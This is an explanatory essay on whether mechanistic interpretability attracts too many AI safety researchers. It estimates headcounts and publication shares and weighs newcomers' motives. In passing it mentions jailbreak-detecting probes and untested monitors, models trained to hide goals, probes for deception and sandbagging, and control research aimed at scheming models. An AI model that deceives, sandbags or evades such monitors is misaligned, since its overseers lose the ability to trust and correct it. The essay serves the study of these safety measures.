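# Does mechanistic interpretability take too much of AI safety's talent?

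## What does it mean to say interpretability draws too much talent?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability (from here on, "interpretability") study the numbers inside an AI model to try to explain how it produces its behaviour. Their work is one of several lines of research within AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Since about 2023, some people in that field have argued that interpretability attracts more researchers, and especially more newcomers, than it should. Someone can hold this view and still think the research is valuable, because the claim is only that the next capable graduate should work on something else.

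### What interpretability researchers do

Developers train modern AI models rather than writing them line by line. They feed a flexible network large amounts of data and adjust its billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, after each example so that the next output is slightly closer to the one they want. When the trained model processes a prompt, it does simple arithmetic with those weights and produces intermediate results, called activations, layer by layer. Researchers can read and change all of these numbers, but they mostly don't know what they mean. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, likened the work of understanding these models to biology in an interview recorded in July 2025 by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. Training, like evolution, produces intricate structure that nobody designed to be readable.

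A small example is a tool that detects harmful requests. Researchers run the model on some harmful prompts and some harmless ones and record the activations at a chosen layer. They then fit a simple classifier called a probe, often just a linear regression, to find the weighted sum of activations that best separates the two groups. The probe computes the same sum on a new prompt and raises a flag if the result passes a threshold. Nanda's team tried probes on kinds of jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a model's refusals) that were not in the probes' training data. The model often complied with the jailbroken request, but a probe could still detect from the model's earlier activations that the request was harmful. Probes take little enough compute to run on every prompt. Nanda cautioned that few people had yet had the chance to attack such monitors, which makes their real-world reliability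 hard to measure.

Researchers use a probe to answer one narrow question about a model. Those pursuing ambitious interpretability try to reverse-engineer most or all of what the model computes. Much of the hope for this has rested on sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many components meant to be understandable to people. Researchers doing pragmatic interpretability use whatever knowledge of the internals helps with a concrete safety task, and compare the result with simpler methods, such as having a second language model read the prompt.

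A newcomer with the same technical skills has other options:

- Evaluations test what a model can do, or tends to do, mostly by observing its behaviour.
- Scalable oversight looks for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily check themselves.
- AI control designs monitoring and restrictions that should prevent serious harm even if a model is trying to cause it.
- Robustness research tries to make models and their safeguards hold up against inputs designed to break them.
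- Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour.
- Technical governance supplies the technical work that rules depend on, such as methods for auditing models and monitoring developers.

Some safety research belongs to more than one area, which makes it hard to count researchers by area. In one experiment Nanda described, Anthropic researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal and set several teams to find it, some of them equipped with a sparse autoencoder, which is an interpretability tool. The people who ran the experiment could be counted under either model organisms or interpretability.

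### How people enter the field

A common route starts with self-study, which in interpretability requires little more than a free online computing notebook and a paper to replicate. Many people then work through ARENA, a programme of coding tutorials that also runs as a taught course. The next step is a mentored research programme, the best known being MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), whose participants are called fellows, or scholars in older sources. A stream is the group of fellows under one mentor or team of mentors. According to MATS's *Summer 2023* page, that cohort had 60 fellows and 15 mentors across 12 research areas, with four weeks of remote training, eight weeks of research in Berkeley and a four-month extension. Fellows who finish a good paper can show it when they apply for jobs at AI companies or non-profits.

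People who already have careers also take this route. Nanda, who has supervised about fifty people, says he has met professors, software engineers and finance researchers through the programme. But applicants to MATS choose a mentor when they apply, so many commit to a research area before they have tried more than one.

### Four claims under one complaint

"Too many people work on interpretability" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

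It can mean that too many newcomers choose interpretability. Evidence for this would come from their early choices, such as course projects, programme applications and first jobs, though these can be hard to interpret. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a critical 2023 essay by Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, pointed to the final projects of ARENA participants. The person who had run that round of the course replied that the projects are meant to teach engineering and group work, and that interpretability suits this purpose. A participant who spends a week on an interpretability project has not necessarily chosen a career in it.

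A different claim is that interpretability takes too large a share of everyone working on AI safety. Assessing this requires a view of what the right share would be and a headcount, ideally in full-time equivalents (FTE), since many researchers split their time. One FTE is one person's full-time work. Interpretability's share of newcomers can differ from its share of the workforce for years. If most newcomers choose interpretability but employers offer few posts in it, its share of working researchers barely changes. An area can also keep a large share of the workforce after newcomers have turned elsewhere, because people who joined earlier still work in it. Segerie was less confident about senior researchers than about junior ones.

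Some critics make a narrower claim, that too many interpretability researchers pursue the ambitious version. Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher, made a related point on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2023). He thought most interpretability work in the safety community aimed at basic understanding rather than engineering applications, and he wanted a more even mix. His distinction isn't quite the same as the one between ambitious and pragmatic work, because basic research can have modest aims. Still, moving people between projects within interpretability would address either complaint. Nanda similarly wants more talented people in interpretability but thinks too large a share of the field's researchers attempt full reverse-engineering. Assessing these claims would require sorting projects by aim and comparing what each kind has delivered, rather than counting everyone in the area.

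Finally, there may be too many applicants for the places that exist. Suppose a hundred people apply to a stream with five places. Interpretability gains five researchers, as it would if thirty had applied. The harm falls on the people who prepared for months and were turned away, some of whom might have won a place in another area. Segerie reported that rejected applicants lose motivation. An area can have too many applicants and still have too few researchers, if mentors' time and employers' budgets limit its growth. *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a late 2025 article in the online AI publication Transformer, reported that MATS applications had risen roughly twentyfold in three years, but that total covers every research area in the programme, so it does not show how much applications to interpretability grew.

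### When a large share is too large

Only one of these claims is about the share of talent, and even a large share would prove little. The question depends on marginal value, the good that one more person in an area would do, rather than the average good done by those already there. *EA Concept*, an explainer from the effective altruism movement (which tries to find the ways of doing the most good), gives the example of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that considers what the next donation to a charity would achieve rather than what the average donation does.

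Adding one more person to an area usually helps less as more people work on it. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* compares this to picking fruit, where the first people take the low-hanging fruit and later arrivals have to reach higher. This is why people consider neglectedness, meaning how few people or resources a problem has relative to its importance. Neglectedness alone is not enough, since an area may be empty because nobody can make progress there. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* therefore lists it beside scale, solvability and personal fit.

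The share of safety researchers who work on interpretability cannot by itself show whether the field draws too much talent, because the best share depends on how promising interpretability is relative to other work. Suppose, as a toy model, that 100 researchers are split between interpretability and everything else, that each doubling of an area's staff adds a fixed amount of good, and that a doubling in interpretability is worth four times as much as a doubling elsewhere. With n people in interpretability and m elsewhere, the next person adds good in proportion to 4/n in interpretability and 1/m elsewhere. The best split makes these equal, so n = 4m, and 80 of the 100 should do interpretability. If a doubling elsewhere is instead worth four times as much, the best number falls to 20. A share of 40 per cent would then be twice what it should be, and the next person would do more than two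 and a half times as much good elsewhere (4/60 against 1/40).

For an individual, the question also depends on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would have done the work if that person had not. *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (80,000 Hours, 2015) illustrates this with a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If another surgeon would have taken the post, the first one's true effect is smaller than 100 lives. The same reasoning suggests that when a fellow turns down a place in a popular stream, interpretability loses only the difference between what that fellow and the next applicant would have contributed. In the article, 80,000 Hours mainly warns against taking this reasoning too far and apologizes for having once presented it too simply. Sometimes no suitable replacement exists, and the top candidate may be much better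 than the runner-up. The person who would otherwise have taken the job is also free to do something useful elsewhere.

Personal fit is how much better or worse a person would do in an area than a typical entrant. A person has a comparative advantage in one kind of work over another if the ratio of their ability in the first to their ability in the second is higher than other people's. Someone can therefore have a comparative advantage in work they do worse than everyone else.

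80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* uses the term a little differently, to mean the job in which a person does most good once a group coordinates. In its example, Carlie would produce 7 units of good in outreach and 2 in research, and Dave would produce 4 and 1. If there is room for both in outreach, both should go there, for a total of 11. If there is one useful post of each kind, Carlie should do outreach and Dave research, for a total of 8 rather than 6. Dave should take the research post because he gives up 3 units by doing so, while Carlie would give up 5. This holds even though he is the worse researcher and his ratio of outreach to research is higher than hers (4 to 1 against 3.5 to 1). But if Dave goes into outreach regardless, Carlie does better to take the research post, where she adds 2 units instead of none. Advice to avoid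 a crowded area likewise depends on what other newcomers will do.

### How the complaint arose

Around the end of 2022, a forum writer, Remmelt, argued that interpretability could not contribute to long-term safety. A sympathetic commenter called it "unfortunate" that "so many talented and well-meaning people" spent their time on it. At that stage, the complaint about talent followed directly from the judgment that the research was hopeless, which meant that any talent spent on it was too much.

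Casper's remarks in May 2023 did not depend on that verdict. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, published that August, made a complaint about junior researchers part of a long case against the research itself. The first replies separated the complaint from the case. One commenter strongly disagreed with Segerie's reasoning and called interpretability the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning, but agreed that, on the essay's figures, people were "probably overweighting it". Segerie later became more hopeful about interpretability but stood by the essay's view of priorities.

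By 2024 the concern had reached the institutions that train newcomers. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* listed a move away from "such a large interpretability dominance" among the program's planned changes. But in *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with people in the field, mechanistic interpretability was still among the three research directions that excited respondents most, along with black-box evaluations (tests that look only at a model's outputs) and governance research. At the end of 2024, John Wentworth made a broader criticism in his essay *The Field of AI Alignment*, arguing that newcomers in any area tend to "gravitate toward easy things and away from hard things".

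In 2025 Nanda, one of the people who had done most to build mechanistic interpretability, said he expected it to be "disproportionately oversubscribed". The Transformer article quoted a harsher critic, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who called the surge of interest "misguided" and traced it to the views of Anthropic's leadership and associated grantmakers. Academics who study language processing made a separate complaint in the article, which moving some trainees to other areas would not resolve. They said interpretability trainees ignore mainstream academic venues and so rediscover existing methods.

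The main reservation about this complaint is that nobody can reliably predict which topics will matter. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, by an academic at Stanford, cites language generation, which was once a niche topic, and reinforcement learning, which was deeply unfashionable until 2022, and warns of the damage done by steering people away from topics that later prove significant. This uncertainty is a good reason not to close interpretability off, but a weaker reason for most newcomers to choose it, since the next neglected topic to become central could be one that few of them are now considering.

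## How many AI safety researchers work on interpretability?

About one in five technical AI safety researchers work on interpretability, based on the public dataset of headcounts by organisation in Stephen McAleese's forum post *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). The same data can give a share as low as 11% or as high as 25%, depending on how one classifies a few large organisations and whom one counts in the total.

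### A headcount by organisation

McAleese listed organisations that work on technical AI safety and gave each a founding year, a research category and an estimate of its FTEs. The estimates are rough because McAleese made "an intuitive guess" after looking at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and research output. The table at first listed Apart Research twice, with 10 and 40 FTEs. A reader pointed this out, and it now appears once, with 30.

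In September 2025, 67 active organisations had a total of 604 FTEs in technical AI safety, though the table still shows an older total of 645. McAleese estimated that about 500 more worked in non-technical areas such as policy, governance and advocacy.

The post estimates that technical FTEs have grown by 21% a year, based on an exponential curve that McAleese fitted to the totals since 2010. This is probably too low, because the early totals seem inflated. McAleese assumed that each organisation had its present staff from the year it opened, which gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010. One reader guessed that at most 30 people in the whole field did this kind of work in 2015. The model had about 50 for that year, and McAleese agreed that this was too high.

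McAleese named interpretability as one of the three largest categories. Adding up the rows gives 122 FTEs for interpretability, or 20% of the total of 604. Miscellaneous research has 190, evaluations 100, the safety of large language models 82, reinforcement learning 29, security 21 and control 11. Smaller categories make up the other 49. The interpretability FTEs are at ten organisations: Anthropic (40), the start-up Goodfire (29), Transluce (15), David Bau's university group (12), Timaeus (8), Max Tegmark's group at MIT (5), Tilde (5), Guide Labs (4), Simplex (2) and Decode Research (2).

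Six of the ten interpretability organisations opened in 2024, and they employ 57 of the 122 people. The organisations in the table that opened that year employ 83 people in total, so more than two-thirds of those jobs are in interpretability, or about half without Goodfire. None of the five organisations that opened in 2025 has the interpretability label.

### One label per organisation

McAleese gave every organisation a single category, which works for a small group with one subject, such as Timaeus, but not for a large company. The count puts all 40 of Anthropic's safety researchers under interpretability. Arb Research's annual survey of the field, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), lists 13 safety teams at Anthropic, and only one of them is the interpretability team. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes a separate team that trains the company's models to be honest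 and harmless and tests whether they are. Moving all 40 people out of interpretability would leave 82 interpretability researchers, or 14% of the field, but this would overcorrect because some of the 40 do work on interpretability.

McAleese's count also leaves out some interpretability researchers. McAleese put Google DeepMind's 30 researchers under miscellaneous, OpenAI's 15 under language model safety, and the UK AI Security Institute's 50 people under evaluations. But both companies have interpretability teams, and some of the institute's researchers look inside models for signs of sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test.

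Transluce could be counted as an interpretability organisation or not. McAleese called it one, but Arb Research put it under a different heading, for people who use AI to explain AI. The Transluce work listed there includes a study of circuits of neurons, a tool for analysing how AI agents behave, and a set of agents that search for jailbreaks. The last two don't have to involve a model's internals.

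| Change to McAleese's count | Interpretability FTEs | Total FTEs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 122 | 604 | 20% |
| Transluce moves to another category | 107 | 604 | 18% |
| Anthropic moves to another category | 82 | 604 | 14% |
| Anthropic and Transluce both move | 67 | 604 | 11% |
| All of Google DeepMind moves into interpretability | 152 | 604 | 25% |
| Goodfire leaves the dataset | 93 | 575 | 16% |
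| Non-technical safety work joins the total | 122 | 1,104 | 11% |

Some of these errors probably cancel out. Suppose 15 of Anthropic's 40 people work on interpretability, along with 10 of Google DeepMind's 30 and 5 of OpenAI's 15. These are guesses, but they give a total of 112, or 19%, almost the same as the figure from McAleese's labels.

People missing from the table could matter more. Several readers thought McAleese had undercounted safety staff at the big AI companies, and one put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. McAleese agreed this was possible, because the companies were growing fast and many of their staff work on safety only some of the time. Another reader noticed that all the figures for past years had risen since McAleese's 2022 version, and inferred that the true total for 2025 might be 50 to 100% higher than the table's. McAleese attributed part of the rise to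 a change of method. Interpretability's share depends on what the missing people work on. If there are 300 of them, the share is 13% if none work on interpretability and 30% if half do.

### Team sizes at the AI companies

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI do not seem to publish the size of their interpretability teams, so outsiders have to rely on indirect signs.

*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), the website edition of Arb Research's survey, lists eight authors for the post in which Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind set out its new approach in late 2025. Some authors may have come from outside the team and some members may not have signed, but eight would be a plausible minimum for the team's size. Adding eight people to McAleese's 122 raises the share by only about one percentage point.

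Anthropic's team is probably larger, though the evidence is thin. Anthropic's *Research Manager, Interpretability*, a job advertisement, calls interpretability one of the company's "core research bets" on safety and describes the team as fast-growing, but doesn't give its size. In late November 2026, Anthropic's research pages had 35 posts from the interpretability team, 50 from the alignment team, 38 from the Frontier Red Team (which tests what models are capable of) and 30 from the Societal Impacts team. Interpretability's share was 23%. This is a poor guide to staffing, since one post might take two people a month and another twenty people a year, and the interpretability and alignment teams also have their own blogs.

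It is also possible that McAleese's figure of 40 is close to the size of Anthropic's interpretability team alone. The interpretability count would then be about right, but the total would omit the company's other safety researchers, so interpretability's share would still be too high. Each 100 missing people added from other areas would lower the share by about three percentage points.

### Counting publications instead

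Arb Research's survey provides a check that does not depend on headcounts. Arb scraped more than 3,000 links to work published between the end of November 2024 and the end of November 2025, including papers with "AI safety", "AI alignment" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, everything by about 120 known safety researchers, and posts from two forums. A language model did a first sort, and Arb then reclassified the results by hand. Arb spent only about two hours on each research agenda.

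The agendas contain about 772 listings. The 14 agendas that Arb Research groups under "White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)" have 202 of these, or 26%. The 12 evaluation agendas have 183, or 24%, and control has 22. Some papers are counted more than once because they appear under several agendas. For example, a study that used linear probes to detect strategic deception is listed under both lie detectors and the monitoring of concepts.

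Publication counts probably exaggerate how many people work on interpretability. Arb Research acknowledges that it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that people can already write papers about. It estimates that more than 100 FTEs work on safeguards, such as the classifiers companies use to block jailbreaks, but lists only six outputs from them. For sparse coding, which is mostly research on sparse autoencoders, it estimates 50 to 100 FTEs and lists 44 outputs. An engineer who maintains a company's classifier may publish nothing for a year, while a student who improves a sparse autoencoder will want to publish a paper.

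Arb Research's FTE estimates are too imprecise to show what share of AI safety researchers work on interpretability. The ranges for the white-box agendas add up to 384 to 934 FTEs, and they double-count anyone who works on several agendas. The range for reverse engineering alone is 100 to 200, which could exceed McAleese's figure for all of interpretability.

The figures are more useful for comparing areas. Interpretability and evaluations are about the same size on every measure. McAleese's table gives them 122 and 100 FTEs, Arb Research's survey has 202 and 183 listings, and the low ends of the survey's ranges add up to 384 and 361 FTEs. A newcomer who avoids interpretability only because it is big has nearly as much reason to avoid evaluations.

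Control looks much smaller, with 11 FTEs in McAleese's table and a range of 5 to 50 in Arb Research's. The 11 is too low because it covers only Redwood Research and a one-person organisation called Luthien, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the AI Security Institute also have people working on control. But the gap is similar in publications, with about nine white-box listings for every one on control, and it would remain even if many listings were misclassified.

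Neither McAleese nor Arb Research appears to have repeated the exercise in 2026. At 21% growth, the technical field would have reached about 730 FTEs by September 2026, but that figure doesn't show how many of the new people joined each area.

### Which work counts as interpretability

Arb Research warns that its white-box section "isn't very conceptually clean". The section includes 12 listings on data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour back to particular training examples, and six on comparisons between human and machine learning. Most of this work does not explain behaviour from weights and activations. Without these 18 listings, the count falls from 202 to 184, or 24% of all listings.

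Excluding probes makes a larger difference to the share. Someone can train a probe to catch harmful requests without learning anything about how the model produces its answers. Much the same is true of steering, which changes a model's activations to alter its behaviour. Five of the white-box agendas consist largely of work like this: concept monitoring, activation engineering, lie detectors, the extraction of hidden knowledge, and pragmatic interpretability. Leaving out their 49 listings lowers the share to about 17%. The three agendas closest to ambitious interpretability (reverse engineering, sparse coding and causal abstraction) have 80 listings, or 10%, so critics who object only to the ambitious kind are objecting to much closer to a tenth of the field's output than a quarter.

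A strict definition is also hard to apply over time, because interpretability teams have changed what they do. Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes the Google DeepMind team's move from ambitious to pragmatic work. Nanda had already called himself "a big convert to probes" in the interview with 80,000 Hours. Anthropic's job advertisement defines its interpretability team's field as the attempt to discover how a network's parameters map to meaningful algorithms. But Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), published on 3 December, reports that the team's priorities have "shifted substantially" over the past year. More of its research now aims to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, for example by monitoring activations for misbehaviour that a model does not put into words, or by investigating why a model misbehaved.

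A count of only the people doing ambitious interpretability would fall sharply between 2025 and 2026, even if nobody had left either team, while a count of everyone with "interpretability" in their job title would stay the same. The broad count seems more useful for the question of talent, because a newcomer who joins one of these teams is unavailable to other areas whichever kind of work they do.

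Universities are also hard to classify, because it is unclear which academics count as safety researchers. McAleese's table lists only two university groups under interpretability, Bau's and Tegmark's, with 17 FTEs in total. Arb Research also names academics such as Yonatan Belinkov and Martin Wattenberg, whose groups are not in the table. Many other researchers work on explainable AI because they want a doctor or a loan applicant to be able to understand a model's decision, and they may have no interest in catastrophic risk. Counting them would make interpretability look far larger, but a consistent count would also include academics who work on robustness or reliability for equally ordinary reasons, which would increase the total number of safety researchers too.

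### Whether there is one pool of safety researchers

McAleese told a reader that the count covers teams "working full-time on advancing technical AI safety or interpretability". That wording includes interpretability teams whether or not they work on safety, but other teams only if they do. This biases the count towards interpretability, most obviously among commercial companies.

Goodfire, the main example, is a start-up with outside investors, and its 29 people make up almost a quarter of McAleese's interpretability total. Some of them might otherwise be doing safety research elsewhere, but others might be building AI products. In November 2026, The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. If OpenAI bought the company, McAleese's method would count all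 29 people under language model safety instead of interpretability. Interpretability's share would drop from 20% to 15% even if everyone kept doing the same work.

The total could also be much bigger. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 FTEs "in some sense" work on what it calls iterative alignment, most of them on the teams at AI companies that train finished models to behave as intended. McAleese's table lists only 15 people for all of OpenAI and 30 for Google DeepMind, so it must leave out nearly all of these people. Adding 500 people to the total would cut interpretability's share to 11%. People in the field disagree about whether making a current chatbot follow instructions is safety research, and therefore whether to count them.

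The complaint that interpretability takes too much talent assumes that its researchers would otherwise have done other safety work, which is doubtful for some of them. A physicist who joined an interpretability group because the science was interesting might never have considered evaluations or control, in which case those areas lost nothing. A headcount can't separate such people from those who were choosing between safety areas. People making that choice are probably most common among fellows in mentored research programmes, whom McAleese's table barely covers. MATS has one row, under miscellaneous research, with 20 FTEs, far fewer than the number of fellows in its summer 2023 cohort.

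## How strongly are newcomers drawn to interpretability, and why?

Interpretability was the most popular choice among newcomers to AI safety in the figures from 2023 and 2024. In the largest set of figures from 2026, it is roughly level with evaluations and control. It has probably become less popular relative to other areas, although several interpretability mentors still get far more applications than most mentors.

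### Choices in 2023 and 2024

Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* includes several figures on newcomers. At ARENA in June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects were on interpretability. Apart Research, which organises AI safety hackathons, attracted 3.12 times as many participants to its interpretability events as to its others. At the three most recent ML4Good bootcamps, which teach machine learning and AI safety to students, everyone started out interested in interpretability.

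Some of this reflects what the courses taught. In 2023 ARENA covered the basics of neural networks, transformers (the type of network behind language models), interpretability, reinforcement learning and training at scale. Interpretability was the only one of these that is a safety research area in its own right, so it was the obvious choice for participants who wanted to do a safety project. At ML4Good, Segerie helped steer students towards interpretability and came to regret it. The Apart figure is harder to explain this way, because people sign up for a hackathon before anyone has taught them anything. But hackathons also differ in their speakers, dates and publicity, so the subject may not account for the whole ratio.

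Applicants to MATS had a wider choice. *AI Safety Fieldbuilding*, by MATS's co-director Ryan Kidd, lists the summer 2024 mentors under seven headings, including evaluations, governance, and oversight and control. MATS looked at the research interests of 1,331 applicants and 54 potential mentors for its summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 programmes, and interpretability came first in both groups. Applicants may have fitted their interests to the places on offer, since Kidd's list has 13 mentors or mentoring pairs under interpretability and no more than eight under any other heading. Even so, the wider choice makes this better evidence of a preference than the ARENA projects.

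### Applications in 2026

Applicants to MATS's summer 2026 cohort first picked one or more broad tracks. Of 2,203 applicants, 1,683 picked empirical research, 687 theory, 445 policy and strategy, and 373 technical governance (MATS, 2026, *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*). The empirical track includes interpretability, evaluations and control, so these numbers show a preference for empirical research over policy work, but not how many applicants were drawn to interpretability.

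Applicants who got through the early screening then chose individual streams. MATS's *A7 — How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* covers the choices of 1,059 people, and MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* groups most of the empirical streams by subject:

| Area | Streams | People who applied to at least one | Share of the 1,059 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | 11 | 699 | 66% |
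| Control and oversight | 13 | 627 | 59% |
| Interpretability | 8 | 604 | 57% |

Interpretability comes third here, but the gaps are small and the counting method favours the other two areas. People applied to an average of 8.6 streams each, and someone who applies to that many is more likely to include one from a group of 13 than one from a group of eight. The counts also leave out Neel Nanda's stream, which has a separate selection process. If 96 people applied to Nanda's stream but to none of the eight interpretability streams in the table, interpretability would overtake evaluations.

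Individual interpretability streams still seem unusually popular. Lee Sharkey's received 396 applications, the most of any stream. Sharkey is one of at least six mentors with a stream in 2026 whom Kidd had listed under interpretability two years earlier. Those six streams averaged about 266 applications, compared with 189 for the other 40, a few of which also involve interpretability. But the six varied widely, with 333 applications for Arthur Conmy's stream and 147 for Stephen Casper's. Mauricio Baker, whom Kidd had listed under governance, received 358.

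Some applicants may choose a project more for the mentor or the mentor's employer than for the subject. The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) runs remote three-month projects with mentors. For autumn 2025, SPAR (2025) offered more than 80 projects, over 30 of them on AI policy. The most popular project received 249 applications and the least popular received five. SPAR tells applicants that well-known mentors and prestigious organisations usually attract more applicants. Conmy works at Google DeepMind, so he might attract many of the same people even if he studied something else.

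In January 2026, ARENA's course gave a week each to interpretability, reinforcement learning and evaluations. That summer, ARENA added material on control and alignment science. Before each course, participants rated their own skills out of 10. The January group averaged 3.7 for interpretability, 4.0 for reinforcement learning and 4.5 for evaluations. The summer group averaged 3.7, 3.0 and 3.7. If nearly everyone still began with interpretability, its score would probably be the highest, but it was the lowest in January and tied with evaluations in the summer. However, these groups had only 29 and 26 people, and participants may judge themselves more harshly in a harder subject.

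MATS received 1,184 completed applications for summer 2024 and 2,210 for summer 2026, according to its *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*. The number of applicants interested in interpretability could therefore have grown even if their share of the pool fell substantially.

### Why interpretability appeals

Most of what is known about the causes comes from researchers describing themselves and their students. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that interpretability is "an enormous nerd snipe", meaning a puzzle that technically minded people find hard to leave alone. In early work, for example, he studied the weights of a small model trained on modular addition (adding numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2) until he could see how it got its answers. The model had learned an unexpectedly elegant algorithm that used Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Nanda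 had heard that neural networks were inscrutable and had found the idea depressing, so results like this made him hope that researchers could understand everything important in a model.

Rob Wiblin, who was interviewing Nanda, asked whether control and scalable oversight aren't just as absorbing. Nanda replied that most safety researchers are bad at marketing. He suggested that control could be presented as a contest of wits against a possibly superhuman schemer, with puzzles for people to solve, but said researchers had rarely done this. If he is right, people prefer interpretability to other areas partly because it is better marketed, and not only because they enjoy its puzzles.

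Publicity may also explain some of the preference. Nanda calls the marketing of research one of his hobbies and thinks several of his colleagues are good at it too. Interpretability also produces a lot of striking demonstrations, in which anyone can see that something has worked, whether or not it helps with safety. In one that Segerie described, David Bau and colleagues studied a model that generates pictures of churches and found the units most responsible for the trees. When they switched those units off, the trees disappeared.

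Demonstrations like this can impress people more than they should. Nanda's example was Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's model whose internals the company altered so that it kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Few of the people excited about it asked him whether a written instruction would have had the same effect. He suspects that it wouldn't quite have. He also assumes that 95% of people on Twitter read only the first post in a thread and so miss the caveats.

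Segerie thinks the AI safety community judges interpretability by a lower standard than other work. In 2023 researchers found text that could jailbreak leading models, and they did it without interpreting the models' internals. Segerie suspected the community would have "gone wild" if interpretability research had produced the same result. Nobody can check this, but Casper had made a similar complaint.

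Interpretability also suits people who like quick results. A beginner can write and run an experiment on a small model within hours and finish a small project in one to five days. Nanda says that short feedback loops motivate him a lot and that other fields don't always have them. Low computing costs also help, because people don't need a laboratory's hardware. This is an advantage over research that involves training large models, but much less of one over evaluations, since evaluators can query an existing model over the internet, as ARENA's students do.

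Interpretability also attracts newcomers because it has good teaching materials, though this advantage may be temporary. In mid-2025 Nanda thought it had better tutorials and was easier to get into than newer areas such as control and model organisms. ARENA has since narrowed the gap with a new chapter on alignment science by Callum McDougall, who also wrote its interpretability tutorials.

Newcomers seem to choose interpretability because they can start straight away, without anyone's permission or money, rather than because the work is easy. ARENA describes its interpretability week as arguably the most technically demanding part of the course. The January participants estimated that they would have needed 3.2 weeks to learn the material on their own, slightly more than the 3.0 weeks they estimated for reinforcement learning.

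### Salaries and commercial incentives

A more cynical explanation is that interpretability is popular because it benefits AI companies. *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, a short forum essay, compares it with the space race, which at its peak took 4.4% of the US federal budget. Landing a rocket at a chosen spot on the moon requires much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city, so scientists could think of themselves as explorers while the government funded their work for military reasons. Similarly, the essay argues, interpretability researchers can believe they are working purely on safety while companies use the discoveries to find inefficiencies in their models and build better products.

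The essay applies this argument to newcomers too. Many training programmes prepare people for jobs with high salaries and prestige, which are a poor guide to whether the work reduces risk. People also tend to copy those who look successful. Interpretability researchers have money, confidence and a growing community, while an older kind of researcher admits to not knowing what they are doing and expects to need a lot of careful philosophy and mathematics.

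In the discussion that followed, one commenter doubted that interpretability gets much more funding because of its direct commercial value. This commenter guessed that companies fund less than half of their safety work for directly commercial reasons, at least on teams whose stated aim is to prevent an AI takeover. Another thought the main commercial incentive was the job training that interpretability provides. They argued that it prepares people for ordinary machine learning jobs better than any other kind of safety research, and that a fair number of young researchers choose it partly for that reason.

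The first commenter said this could mean two different things. Companies might support interpretability to produce engineers they can later move to product work, or individuals might choose it to keep their options open. The commenter found the second plausible or even likely. They doubted the first, especially at Google DeepMind, but said it might play some part in junior hiring at Anthropic. The other commenter replied that companies know how to assess this kind of work and that it fits easily into their existing recruitment.

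A third person asked whether cause and effect might run the other way, with people who already have machine learning experience choosing interpretability because it suits them. Segerie, for example, started with a background in mathematics and machine learning, wondered how to reuse it, and went into interpretability "without asking too many questions". In that case, the prospect of a well-paid job need not have had any influence.

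The little evidence on trainees' plans doesn't suggest that many are using safety courses as a way into ordinary AI jobs. By the end of ARENA's summer 2026 course, 25 of the 26 participants had a job in AI safety or alignment, were in a hiring process for one, or were applying or planning to apply. The other was heading for a field between AI safety and biosecurity. But ARENA selects people who seem likely to go into safety, and the participants were describing their plans to the organisers. Their choices five years later would be better evidence, as would the careers of people who taught themselves interpretability without joining a programme.

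The rocket essay's writer later stood by its main claim, that interpretability cannot save the world by itself and could speed up AI development, but acknowledged commenters' other explanations for the field's popularity, including job training. The career motive is a plausible part of the field's appeal, but it is unclear from the discussion how large a part.

### From appeal to bias

If people choose interpretability for reasons unrelated to its usefulness, it seems to follow that too many choose it. Nanda draws roughly this conclusion in the 80,000 Hours interview, saying that a bias towards a field leads to "systematic bad resource allocation".

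The conclusion doesn't quite follow. Suppose 20 of every 100 newcomers would choose interpretability if they cared only about usefulness, and its other attractions raise this to 35. That is too many if the best number is 25, but too few if it is 50. The best number could be that high because newcomers may misjudge how useful interpretability is. Other areas also have their own attractions, so it matters whether interpretability has more of them than its rivals do. Someone might go into evaluations because a government institute is hiring, or into governance because they like politics.

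Some of interpretability's attractions also make the research better. Someone who can test an idea in an afternoon can test more ideas and find out sooner which are wrong. In reply to Segerie, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that people seeking fundamental breakthroughs should look for deep problems, fascinating phenomena and rapid feedback from reality, all of which he saw in interpretability. He compared the demand for a practical justification to asking Galileo what astronomy was for. On this view, what attracts newcomers to the field is also a sign of its promise.

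Segerie answered that one could use the same argument to defend almost any interesting research. He thought the only way to judge a research direction is to examine its plans and list the main difficulties. Ngo replied that such a test would have ruled out almost all great science. Both have a point, but a field can be fascinating and give quick feedback without teaching anyone how to make AI safe.

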